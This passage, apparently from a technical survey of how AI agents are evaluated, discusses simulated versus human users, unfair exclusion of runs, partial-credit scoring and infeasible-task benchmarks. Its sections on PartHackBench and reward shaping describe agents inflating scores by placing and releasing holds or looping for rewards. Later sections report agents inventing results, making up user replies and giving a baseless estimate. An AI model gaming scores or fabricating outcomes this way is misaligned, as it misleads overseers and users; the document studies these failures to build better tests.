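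Seshadri and colleagues had run every task five times with a simulated customer. For the human study, they chose 18 of these tasks, three from each level of success from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth. Each person did four of the tasks by chatting with the agent.

The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the US participants, compared with 50% for simulated customers on the same tasks. The differences were much larger when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had completed them with simulated customers. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed three times out of five.

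The first of these gaps may partly come from how the tasks were chosen. A task that the agent can complete 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of five failures in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks would probably have shown a few successes if the agent had tried them again with the same simulated customer. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the second gap, since there is no reason for a task with a 60% success rate to get harder on a second try. But with only three tasks per level, one awkward task could make a large difference.

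Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched by difficulty, and judged who was at fault.

| Who was at fault | Simulated customers | Human customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The agent was at fault in 22 failed conversations with simulated customers and 11 with people. Sampling error alone could put the true difference anywhere from about 5 to 44 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that people are ambiguous, misunderstand things and only partly comply, while simulated customers follow their instructions more precisely.

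The table doesn't show that the agent works better with people. The shares add up to 100%, so when customers make more mistakes, the agent's share falls even if the agent makes just as many. A customer's mistake can also end a conversation before the agent can make one. For example, an agent that would have mishandled the refund gets no blame if the customer gives the wrong order number at the start.

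Whether the agent is at fault also depends on what it is expected to do. If a customer says "change it to the other bottle" and the agent picks the wrong one, the customer was vague, but the agent could have asked which one she meant. Either of them could have prevented the failure, so both could be fully responsible under Chockler and Halpern's definition of degree of responsibility.

A grader who blamed the agent's failures on unclear customers would hide that the agent served speakers of one dialect worse than speakers of another. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who speak mostly Standard American English and in 39.4% of those with Black Americans who speak mostly African American Vernacular English. The gap persisted after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent also more often took the right kind of action with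 the wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item, when talking with the Black speakers (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for the white speakers).

### Scoring the simulated user too

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) scored the simulated user separately from the agent. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven other models took turns playing the user in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. Changing only the user model moved the agent's mean reward between 0.644 and 0.796.

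| Domain | Tasks | Agent's lowest reward | Agent's highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 114 | 0.588 | 0.886 |
| Airline | 50 | 0.640 | 0.920 |
| Telecom | 114 | 0.833 | 0.965 |
| Banking | 97 | 0.412 | 0.458 |

About half of the overall range comes from a single user model, GPT-5.4-mini. Without it, the mean reward ranges from 0.720 to 0.796. A tester can therefore remove much of the problem by avoiding the worst simulated users. The remaining gap of nearly 8 points would still be enough to change the ranking of agents of similar ability.

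The simulated user's score is the share of runs in which it followed every rule that applied to its role. For each task, a language model wrote four to eight rules based on the user's private instructions, and a second model checked them. The rules include not inventing information and continuing until the goal is met. The best simulated user followed all its rules in 86% of runs, and the worst did so in 60%.

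In 24.4% of the runs where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one rule, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer, for example, opened the conversation with a name and phone number. Giving information early changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average. But in successful runs with such users, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions, so it earned the same reward for less work.

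Partial credit is more vulnerable to this than a pass/fail score. Suppose the workshop task has a checkpoint for asking the client how many people will come, and the client gives the number in her first message. An agent that sensibly doesn't ask would lose the point. Wording the checkpoint as "the agent has the headcount" avoids that but gives the agent a point for something the client did. It would be better to mark the checkpoint as not applicable, as with the joining details in the careful run.

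A simulated user can break its instructions and still behave realistically. Many real customers give their name and number straight away, and Jain and Sandhu state that they measure whether the user follows its instructions, not how human it is. The early disclosure is an error only because the task was meant to test whether the agent would ask.

Less often, the user departed from its goal, for instance by stopping early or accepting something its instructions ruled out. These errors did much more harm, and the agent's success rate was about 52 points lower when they occurred. The resulting failures are the most likely to be wrongly blamed on the agent.

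Simulated users also broke their rules often in Jain and Sandhu's telecom runs, where the best user kept all its rules only 78% of the time and the worst 25%. Barres and colleagues credit the telecom tools with making their simulated user more reliable, because the phone's settings limit what the user can do. Much of the rule-breaking was early disclosure, which the earlier count may have treated more leniently. But one simulated user also said it was turning off airplane mode without doing so. The workshop equivalent is a client who writes "I've approved the quote" without pressing the button, so a grader should check the booking system as well as the client's message.

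The judge that applied the rules missed many of the user's errors. In telecom, a program can also check whether the user took every action the task needed. The program found that the user had missed an action in 54 of 658 runs, and in 23 of those 54 the judge had passed the user on every rule.

### Removing runs that someone else spoiled

A tester who can identify the user's errors can discard the affected runs and repeat them. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that talk on the phone. The caller is a simulated user with a goal and a decision tree that specifies, for example, which flights to accept. Before a call is scored, a language model checks whether the caller behaved as instructed, and a second check tests whether the caller's synthetic speech was accurate. If the call fails either check, the program repeats it. Across four agents,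 12.0% of calls had to be repeated.

Nearly all the repeats happened because a call failed the check on the caller's behaviour. In 63.9% of the calls that failed this check, the caller hung up too early, for instance by giving a piece of information and ending the call in the same turn. The caller departed from its decision tree in 52.9% and withheld something the agent asked for in 28.6%. Many calls had more than one of these faults.

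Another remedy keeps the original runs but leaves some of them out of the calculation. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, used it while testing ways to make simulated users behave more like real ones. They had 483 conversations between people and an agent running GPT-5.2, on the airline and retail tasks. A language model read each failed conversation and put the failure down to the agent, the user or the test environment. Researchers had first corrected its labels and categories over three batches of 100, and in the last batch they changed only one label. Adjusted success is then

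$$\frac{n_S}{n_S + n_A}$$

where $n_S$ is the number of successes and $n_A$ the number of failures attributed to the agent. For the human conversations, this raised the success rate from 0.61 to 0.75.

Most of that rise probably didn't come from removing users' mistakes. Out of 100 conversations, 61 succeeded, and an adjusted rate of 0.75 implies about 20 agent failures, which leaves 19 that were removed. Kantharuban and Mueller attribute 21% of failures to users, or about 8 of the 39, so the other 11 or so must have been attributed to the environment. These counts are approximate because the published rates are averages over two domains. Removing only the users' failures would have given a rate of about 0.66.

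They attributed 21% of failures to users, far below the 62.2% that Seshadri and colleagues also found for people on similar tasks. The agents and participants were different, but a stronger agent should make fewer mistakes, which would tend to raise the users' share. The two teams very likely used different criteria for deciding whether a failure was the user's or the agent's.

In two of Kantharuban and Mueller's examples, the user gave the agent false information. In the first, a passenger falsely claimed that the airline had cancelled the flight, and the agent cancelled the booking and gave a refund without checking. Kantharuban and Mueller counted this as the agent's failure because checking was its job. In the second, a simulated passenger asked for four bags when its instructions said three and gave the wrong reservation number, and the agent did as it was told. They counted this as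 the user's failure because they didn't expect the agent to catch the errors.

### When a poor agent causes the user's error

Both remedies are fair only if the errors they remove had nothing to do with the agent. Suppose two agents each handle 100 workshop bookings, and one of them writes confusing messages. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Clear agent | Confusing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 70 | 50 |
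| Agent's own failures | 20 | 20 |
| Client errors unrelated to the agent | 10 | 10 |
| Client errors that the agent provoked | 0 | 20 |
| Success rate over all runs | 70% | 50% |
| Success rate without any client errors | 78% | 71% |
| Success rate without unrelated client errors | 78% | 56% |

If a tester drops every run with a client error, the gap between the agents falls from 20 points to about 6, because most of the confusing agent's faults showed up as client mistakes. Dropping only the runs with errors unrelated to the agent avoids this. Repeating runs until the client makes no mistake is useful for keeping each task's weight the same, but it doesn't reduce the bias, because the repeated runs have the same expected success rate as those that were clean the first time.

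Bogavelli and colleagues try to remove only the calls with caller errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Their judge can see the agent's tool calls, which the caller can't. It may use them to clear the caller, but it has to judge the caller's behaviour by what the agent said aloud. It clears a caller who hangs up after the agent has reported an error, demanded something the caller can't provide, or claimed to have done something it hasn't. The call then stays in the results and counts against the agent.

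That rule is sensible for obvious provocation but will miss milder kinds. If an agent reads out eight flights without pausing and the caller accepts an unsuitable one, the judge would probably blame the caller and repeat the call, because a suitable choice was available. Yet another part of the same benchmark would penalize the agent for overloading the caller with options.

The adjusted rate has a similar weakness, as do failures attributed to the environment. Kantharuban and Mueller give the example of a conversation that reached its length limit while the customer was still asking about prices. The agent had done nothing wrong, but a slow agent will reach such a limit more often than a quick one, so leaving those runs out would make the slow agent look better than it is.

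They also warn that the adjustment compares groups of runs that were selected separately. Their results allow a rough test of how much this matters. They ran the same agent with 13 simulated users, each a combination of a language model and a method of making it act like a customer. If the adjusted rate measured only the agent's skill, it should be about the same for all 13. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85, while the unadjusted rate ranged from 0.07 to 0.73.

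The adjustment sometimes works very well. With one simulated user, the agent's success rate fell to 0.29, and 83% of the failures were attributed to the user. The adjusted rate was 0.74, almost the same as the agent's rate with people. The adjustment was least accurate with simulated users based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model. These users may have confused the agent into making mistakes that were counted as its own, which would be the same bias in the opposite direction.

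The simplest way to check for provoked errors is to publish the share of runs removed for each agent. If weaker agents have a larger share removed, that suggests they are causing some of the errors. With simulated users, a tester can also go back to the message just before the error, replace it with a clear one, and generate the client's reply several times. If the client now approves the right quote, the agent's wording was at least part of the cause. This doesn't work with a real client, who would remember the first message.

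Even a perfectly fair exclusion discards too much for partial credit, because it removes a whole run when only one step was spoiled. Adjusted success would leave out the careful workshop run and lose the evidence that the agent chose suitable venues and wrote complete enquiries. Scoring the controlled steps that the agent reached would keep that evidence.

### When the other party is another AI agent

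Some venues may use their own AI agent to answer enquiries. That makes the other party much easier to examine, since a tester can rerun it and send it any message. The useful tests are then of each agent alone and of the two together.

For step C, the first test would check whether the client's agent sent a complete enquiry, regardless of whether the venue's agent understood it. The second would give the venue's agent a complete enquiry written by the tester and check whether it offers a room when one is free and declines when none is. The third would let the two agents deal with each other and check that both sides' records show the same booking.

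| Client's agent alone | Venue's agent alone | Together | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The venue's agent mishandles good enquiries |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The client's agent sends poor enquiries |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The venue's agent made up for a poor enquiry |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The two agents don't fit together |

The third row repeats the careless run with a program that guessed the headcount or looked it up. The fourth row shows why testing each side alone isn't enough. If the client's agent writes "04/11" for 4 November and the venue's agent reads it as 11 April, each can pass its own test and the participants will still arrive at an empty building. Neither agent broke a rule it was given, so the first fix is to add a rule for how to write dates.

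## Tests of whether partial-credit scores can be inflated

A grader can also give credit that an agent didn't earn. For example, one agent in The Agent Company renamed another user, and a grader that checked only names would have given it credit. Anyone who read the log would spot that trick, but a high partial score is harder to challenge. If one run scores 0.5 and a suspicious one scores 0.75, the second may simply have got more done.

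*PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing only runs that made the same progress. It pairs an honest run with an adversarial one that a language model wrote to collect as many points as possible. If both runs end in the same position and the adversarial one scores higher, the extra points are the scorer's error.

### Pairing runs that made equal progress

Each task takes place in a small simulated environment where tools create, change, delete and restore records. Each task has three to five conditions that should be true at the end. A log lists each successful operation, who performed it and what it changed.

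For every run, a program that the scorers can't see works out two vectors, or lists of ones and zeros. The state vector has a 1 for each condition that is true at the end. The attribution vector has a 1 for each condition that is true at the end and that the agent was the last to affect. For condition $g_j$ and final state $s_T$,

$$c_{\text{state},j} = \mathbf{1}[g_j(s_T)], \qquad c_{\text{agent},j} = \mathbf{1}[g_j(s_T)] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{latest cause of } g_j \text{ is the agent}]$$

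To find the latest cause, the program reads the log backwards until it reaches an event that changed something relevant to the condition. Whoever made that change gets all the credit. If the agent creates a record, someone deletes it and a third party restores it, the third party gets the credit.

The program accepts a pair of runs only if they match on both vectors, entry by entry. Suppose conditions 1 and 2 are true at the end of both runs, but the agent brought about only condition 1 in one run and only condition 2 in the other. The program rejects this pair even though the agent's share is the same in both runs.

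In the workshop example, the three conditions might be that the client has a shortlist, each venue has a complete enquiry, and a venue is holding the date. In the honest run, the agent meets the first two and stops. In the adversarial run, it does the same, then places a free hold through a venue's website and releases it an hour later. Both runs end at (1, 1, 0) on both vectors, so final-state scoring gives each of them 2/3. Historical scoring gives the adversarial run full marks because all three conditions were true for an hour. This inflates its score by 1/3.

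### What the experiment found

The attacker, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had three attempts at each of 18 tasks and produced a matching run for 15. Under historical scoring, these runs scored an average of 0.252 higher than the honest runs they were paired with. Five of the 15 pairs showed no inflation, and in the other ten it ranged from 0.25 to 0.60.

Two of those ten figures, 0.450 and 0.267, are odd because the share of true conditions in a task with three, four or five conditions can't rise by either amount. The scorer may count something finer than whole conditions, or the results may contain errors, so the exact average deserves some caution.

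Historical scoring by definition overrates any run that gets further and then goes back. Yang and colleagues showed that a language model could find permitted ways to do this in 10 of the 18 tasks, with only three attempts at each.

Final-state scoring showed no inflation, which also follows from the definitions because the pairs match on every condition it tests. The results of a second test, in which the experimenters undid part of an honest run and checked whether its score fell, follow from the definitions too. Historical scores fell in none of the 14 reversals because they can't fall. Final-state scores fell in all 14 because the test included only reversals that made a condition false. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that both results are checks on the method rather than discoveries.

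The results for model judges are empirical findings, since no definition determines how a judge will score a run. One judge used DeepSeek and was given the task's conditions. The other used Gemini 2.5 Pro and generated its own checklist from the instructions.

| Scorer | Average error on honest runs | Inflation when the attacker targeted historical scoring | Inflation when the attacker targeted this scorer | Reversals noticed |
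|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0 of 14 |
| DeepSeek judge | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.069 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemini judge | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 12 of 14 |
| Final state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 of 14 |

Both judges did much better than historical scoring. The DeepSeek judge's 0.022 comes from a single pair, which it overrated by a third of full marks. But inflation roughly tripled when the attacker targeted the judges directly, and those larger figures are the relevant ones for a developer who trains an agent on a judge's scores. Training would also give the agent far more than three attempts to find weaknesses. The sample is too small to show which judge is better at detecting reversals.

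Binary scoring can't be inflated this way either, but it gave every honest run a zero. Those runs had completed a little over half their conditions on average, so its average error on them was 0.540.

The environment is much simpler than a workshop, with no network, no random failures and nobody else acting at the same time as the agent. The experimenters also asked for the attacks, so the results don't show how often an agent would attempt them unprompted. Attribution got very little testing. Only four tasks were designed for it. In the honest runs, the agent had caused every condition that was true at the end, and adding attribution to the final-state scorer changed none of its results. This gap is serious for a goal like the workshop, where other people decide three of the six steps.

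Many benchmarks already avoid historical scoring by grading the state after the run. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) lists WebArena, AppWorld, OSWorld and AndroidWorld among them. The finding matters most for scorers that award points as the agent passes each milestone, which is also a natural way to reward an agent in training.

### Making the agent give credit back

Researchers met this problem in training long before language models. In a case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect them forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to rewards that weren't based on a potential. A potential $\Phi(s)$ is a number that says how promising a state $s$ is. Under potential-based reward shaping,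 moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent scales down rewards that come one step later.

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the potential is 0.5 when a venue is holding the date and 0 otherwise. An agent places a hold, releases it, and then repeats both steps.

| Action | Bonus for every hold | Potential-based reward |
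|---|---|---|
| Place a hold | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Release it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Place another | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Release it | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0 |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, placing the hold earns $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. Releasing it loses 0.5 one step later, which is discounted to 0.45, so the loop still earns nothing. If the formula left out $\gamma$, the agent would gain 0.05 from the first loop and something from every later one.

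A simpler remedy is to reward each milestone only once. This stops the loop, but it can still change which runs the agent prefers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points this out. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of booking a suitable venue outright, for a reward of 1. If it first spends time getting a hold at an unsuitable venue, the chance drops to 20%. A one-time bonus of 0.5 for the hold makes the detour worth 0.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for booking outright, so the agent takes the detour. With potential-based shaping and $\gamma = 1$, the agent loses the 0.5 when the hold lapses, so the detour is worth only 0.2.

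*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that adding a reward of this form doesn't change which policy is best. Without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model's estimate of progress as the potential and shows that errors in the estimate don't change which policies are best, though they could presumably still slow learning.

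The guarantee comes at a price for partial credit. Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel and the shaping rewards add up to

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the first state and $s_T$ the last. The standard method sets the final potential to zero, so an agent that finishes with a hold in place has to return the 0.5 anyway. Every run from the same starting point therefore gets the same total from shaping, whether the agent nearly finished or did nothing. The rewards guide the agent during the run but leave no credit for unfinished work.

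Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, keep the final potential on purpose. They train agents on long computer tasks and score the files after every turn, so the potential falls if the agent destroys finished work. With $\gamma = 1$ and no progress at the start, the total reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

This is final-state partial credit with most of the reward reserved for finishing. It changes what the agent is trying to achieve, but it gives the designers useful feedback from failures. If an agent passes a task 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail. The agent then learns nothing from a pass/fail reward, because the designers' training method compares attempts with one another. In one group of eight, an attempt completed all the work but never submitted it. Under a pass/fail reward it would score the same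 as the seven incomplete attempts, but under the designers' reward it gets 0.25. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also gives up the strict guarantee to make learning easier.

For the workshop, a potential would remove the benefit of churning holds and spare venue staff the work of processing them. But under Hu and colleagues' version, a hold that lasts still earns credit, so the agent would have a reason to pressure the manager into granting one. The potential also falls when a hold ends, no matter who ends it.

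### When the other party undoes the agent's work

Suppose a venue confirms the date on Monday and cancels on Thursday because of a burst pipe. This run can be compared with the two earlier ones using the same three conditions.

| What happened to the hold | Historical score | Final-state score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never got one | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| The agent placed one and released it | 1 | 2/3 |
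| The venue confirmed one and cancelled it | 1 | 2/3 |

Neither rule distinguishes the agent that released its own hold from the one that lost a booking to a burst pipe. The vectors in *PartHackBench* don't either, because the attribution vector covers only conditions that are true at the end.

The event log does record the difference. A grader can apply the same backward search to a condition that has become false and find who made it false. If the venue did, the grader can mark the hold "reached, then withdrawn by the venue" and leave it out of the score for the agent's own work. A score for delivered value should still count the hold as missing, since the client has no room.

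The cancellation also creates new steps that the agent controls. It should tell the client, correct anything it has told the participants, and write to another venue if there is time. If the run ends five minutes after the cancellation, the agent hardly had a chance to act. If the run ends the following Tuesday and the agent still hasn't told the client, it has failed at a step it controlled. The log therefore needs to record both when the cancellation happened and when the agent could first have seen it.

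Knowing who cancelled a booking doesn't explain why. If the agent books for 30 people and then sends a list of 60 names, the venue may cancel because the room is too small. The venue is then the last cause, even though the agent made the mistake. Yang and colleagues say their rule assigns credit consistently, but they don't claim that it identifies causes in general.

The rule also assigns credit for successes crudely. When a manager confirms a booking, she takes the last action, so the agent gets no credit for the offer. But if she agrees by telephone and the agent enters the booking in the venue's online calendar, the agent gets all the credit. An agent could also claim credit for an entry the manager made by deleting it and typing it in again. *PartHackBench* can't detect this, because the altered run would have a different attribution vector and the program would reject the pair.

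Some of these problems disappear if a checkpoint tests an action the agent took rather than a state that others can change. If a venue withdraws its offer, the agent has still sent a complete enquiry. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) recommends a checklist of required actions, scored separately from the answer. On one research question, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the procedure but got the answer wrong, while GPT-4.1 scored 84 and got it right. Reporting both scores would suit a run that was going well until the pipe burst. Action checks also need care, because an agent could send a complete enquiry and then ask the venue to ignore it.

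A log can also reveal actions that a judge misses in the conversation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded every database change that agents made in airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench. Two people checked 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a change it shouldn't have, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protected. A model judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it could read. A judge using a stronger model passed six. When that judge also had the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations.

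A rule that used no model caught all 11 by checking whether the log showed a change where the task expected none. The rule had a big advantage because the benchmark's answer key specified whether a change was expected, and a company using an agent with real customers has no such key. Still, the comparison shows that a smooth conversation can easily hide a wrong action.

### Credit for doing nothing

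Im's rule can give undeserved credit because it records a correct refusal whenever a task expects no change and the agent makes none, even if the agent never answered the customer.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found the same weakness in the original τ-bench. Some of its tasks are infeasible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The agent should look up the ticket, check the policy and refuse, but for many of these tasks the grader checked only that the database was unchanged. An agent that returned nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent running GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

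An agent that printed the whole database scored slightly higher still, at 40% in airline and 9.6% in retail. A few tasks checked only whether the reply contained certain text, which was in the database.

These findings come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues wrote for people who design and use benchmarks. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found seven with flawed tasks, seven with flawed grading, and shortcomings in the reporting of all ten. One item on the checklist is to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Running such an agent takes almost no resources, and its score would have exposed the problem in τ-bench immediately.

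In March 2026, Barres and colleagues released corrected tasks for the benchmark as part of τ³-bench, and the original version is now marked as outdated. They credit outside audits with many of the fixes, which correct wrong expected actions, clear up ambiguities and tighten the grading. Their announcement doesn't mention runs that pass by doing nothing, so it's unclear how far the corrections address them. A separate cleaned version on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the rest had wrong answers, unclear instructions or other faults.

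*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested the original scorer on the 115 retail tasks and found that it still passes an empty run on five of them. That is about 4%, slightly below the earlier figure of 6%.

Suppose the client wants the workshop on a date when every suitable venue is closed. The right result is no booking and an explanation, but "no booking" was already true before the agent started. A fair test has to check for things the agent made true, such as complete enquiries in the venues' inboxes and an accurate explanation in the client's. Hao and colleagues' rule of leaving out any criterion met at the start has this effect. Scoring the agent on the steps that it controlled and reached also works, because an agent that does nothing could still have made a shortlist, so it scores zero out of one.

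## Tests of whether agents stop when a task cannot be done

A fair grader should give credit for stopping at the right time, but not for doing nothing. An agent that keeps working on an infeasible task wastes money and may invent a result to hand in. Most benchmarks can't measure either problem because their designers remove infeasible tasks.

### Taking away a tool the task needs

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made ordinary tasks infeasible by removing tools. They started with four sets of tasks in which the agent has a fixed list of tools, such as functions for looking up an order or taking a payment. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks, and a program found the tools that every successful run had used. Removing those tools produced 1,036 infeasible tasks.

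Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 268 of them, about 95%, were infeasible. In 8 of the other 15, a remaining tool could replace the missing one. One task, for example, no longer had a dictionary but still had an encyclopedia and a search engine.

Nine models then attempted the tasks. They were instructed to check first whether each task was possible and, if it wasn't, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing, without answering from memory or trying a workaround. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model continued.

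| Model | Feasible tasks completed | False continue rate | Tokens used when it stopped | Tokens used when it carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
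| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

The best model carried on in almost a quarter of the infeasible tasks, even when explicitly told to check. Carrying on used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping. Stopping could save less than this on a given task, because the tasks on which a model stops may also be simpler.

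The false continue rate also counts some behaviour that a user might not mind. Cheng and colleagues read 100 of the runs that carried on and found that in 91 the model gave an answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. Some questions may also be easy to answer without tools, such as defining a common word without a dictionary. The paper describes these runs as correct completions, but its counts equal the total number of runs that carried on, so it's unclear how many of the answers were right.

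The largest Qwen model sometimes lost marks because it suggested outside services to the user rather than saying that it had to stop. It tended to do this when it reasoned at length before replying, and its false continue rate was 44.7% with this reasoning and 40.0% without it. A client whose workshop has fallen through would find those suggestions more useful than being told only that the agent had to stop.

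### Why feasible tasks belong in the score

An agent that always gives up has a false continue rate of zero. Suppose three agents each attempt 100 feasible tasks and 100 infeasible ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Agent | Feasible tasks completed | Infeasible tasks on which it stopped | False continue rate | Share of all tasks handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives up | 0 | 100 | 0% | 50% |
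| Never gives up | 60 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| Usually stops when it should | 55 | 75 | 25% | 65% |

An agent that always gives up would get a perfect score on infeasible tasks alone. The score in the last column therefore also covers feasible tasks, which count as correct only if the agent completes them. Cheng and colleagues calculate the same kind of combined score, and GPT-5.5 has the highest average of the nine models, at 61.2%.

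An agent can still get a higher combined score by giving up if the feasible tasks are hard enough. The part of the test based on τ-bench has 165 feasible tasks and 107 infeasible ones. An agent that always stopped immediately would score 107/272, or 39%, and beat all nine models, the best of which scored 37.1%. Reporting the rates for feasible and infeasible tasks side by side is therefore safer.

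(The τ-bench results are also puzzling. The infeasible tasks are supposed to come from tasks that GPT-5.5 and the other two models had all solved, but GPT-5.5's success rate in the main test implies that it solved only about 32 of the 165. The two stages must have differed somehow, perhaps in the prompt or the number of attempts.)

Cheng and colleagues split the work between a planner, which decides what tools the task needs, and an executor, which uses them. Qwen3.5-122B carried on in 57.8% of infeasible tasks when working alone, but in only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. This result is hard to interpret because the pairs attempted only infeasible tasks. Working out the requirements before acting could well help an agent notice a missing tool, but the planner may also have become too ready to stop. The paper's combined score for each pair uses the executor's success rate from when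 it worked alone, so a planner that refused every task would get the best possible score.

### Recognising a blocker and acting on it

An agent can notice that a task is infeasible and still carry on. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) test separately whether an agent correctly judges if the task is feasible (knowing), does what that judgement calls for (acting), and keeps a sound judgement when someone questions it while staying willing to correct a bad one (holding).

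One set of tests uses blocked versions of command-line tasks and of retail tasks from τ²-bench, and keeps the feasible originals for comparison. In one blocked task, the agent has to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. Others have conflicting requirements, or a blocker that the agent can discover only after starting work.

To get full credit on a blocked task, the agent must identify the blocker, avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. In an early test on 64 blocked command-line tasks, an agent running GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 (84%) but got full credit in only 26 (41%). In some of the other 28, the agent may have explained the problem but not abandoned the task in the required form, so it didn't necessarily ignore the blocker every time.

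The agent itself also has to decide to stop. In one trial, Chen and colleagues used a harness (the prompts and control code around the model) that filed the notice of abandonment automatically. A simple check gave credit for 53 of the 64 tasks, although the agent hadn't written any of the notices. An evaluator comparing models should care who wrote the notice, even if a user may not.

Chen and colleagues then searched automatically for better harnesses, leaving the model unchanged. One search rewarded only correct stops. Full credit rose from 45% to 94% on the command-line tasks used in that search. They tested blocked retail tasks that the search hadn't used, but didn't do the same for command-line tasks.

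| Harness | Blocked retail tasks with full credit | Feasible retail tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 8 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Chosen for correct stops only | 8 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Chosen for correct stops and completed tasks | 10 of 32 | 19 of 32 |

Rewarding the agent only for correct stops did not improve its results on new blocked tasks, and the number of feasible tasks it completed fell from 19 to 9. Each figure comes from one run per task, so the two extra successes in the bottom row could be chance. The fall in completed tasks is less likely to be chance, and it is a strong reason not to train an agent on infeasible tasks alone.

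Blockers that appeared partway through a task were the hardest. On the new retail tasks, all three harnesses failed all 11 such tasks, even under a more lenient rule that didn't check the agent's reason. This suggests that agents would also struggle with goals like the workshop, in which nothing seems wrong until a venue replies.

To test whether the agent would stick to its judgements, Chen and colleagues asked it once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. On the retail tasks, it corrected 58% of its wrong judgements and abandoned only 2.5% of its right ones. On the command-line tasks, 13% of its correct stops no longer counted as correct after the request, and none of its failures to stop became correct stops. The command-line tasks were judged by a stricter standard after the request than before it, which may explain some of the losses.

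The workshop client might well ask "Are you sure?" after three refusals. The agent should check its inbox again in case a venue has changed its answer. If none has, it should repeat what it said. It shouldn't treat the client's doubt as permission to go back to a manager who has already refused.

### Inventing a way to finish

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) recorded agents at work and froze each run just before a decision where the agent might invent something. They then gave the instructions, history and current screen to other models and asked for the next action. In tasks with an unreachable goal, the right action was to report the problem. Clicking a button that didn't exist counted as an invention, and continuing to search without reaching a conclusion earned partial credit.

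The models that completed the test invented something in 41% to 65% of these situations. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. A language model did the scoring and agreed with human judgements only about 76% of the time. The test covers a single action, so it can't show whether an agent would have noticed its mistake a step later.

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent in The Agent Company that asked a simulated manager for permission to take down some code repositories. When she asked how long they would be offline, the agent told her one to two weeks, though it had no basis for that estimate. They also report that agents may make up a user's reply when none has arrived and then act on it, but they don't say how often this happens. In the workshop, an agent that did this could send 30 people to a venue that had never replied.

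### When the agent can't know whether to stop

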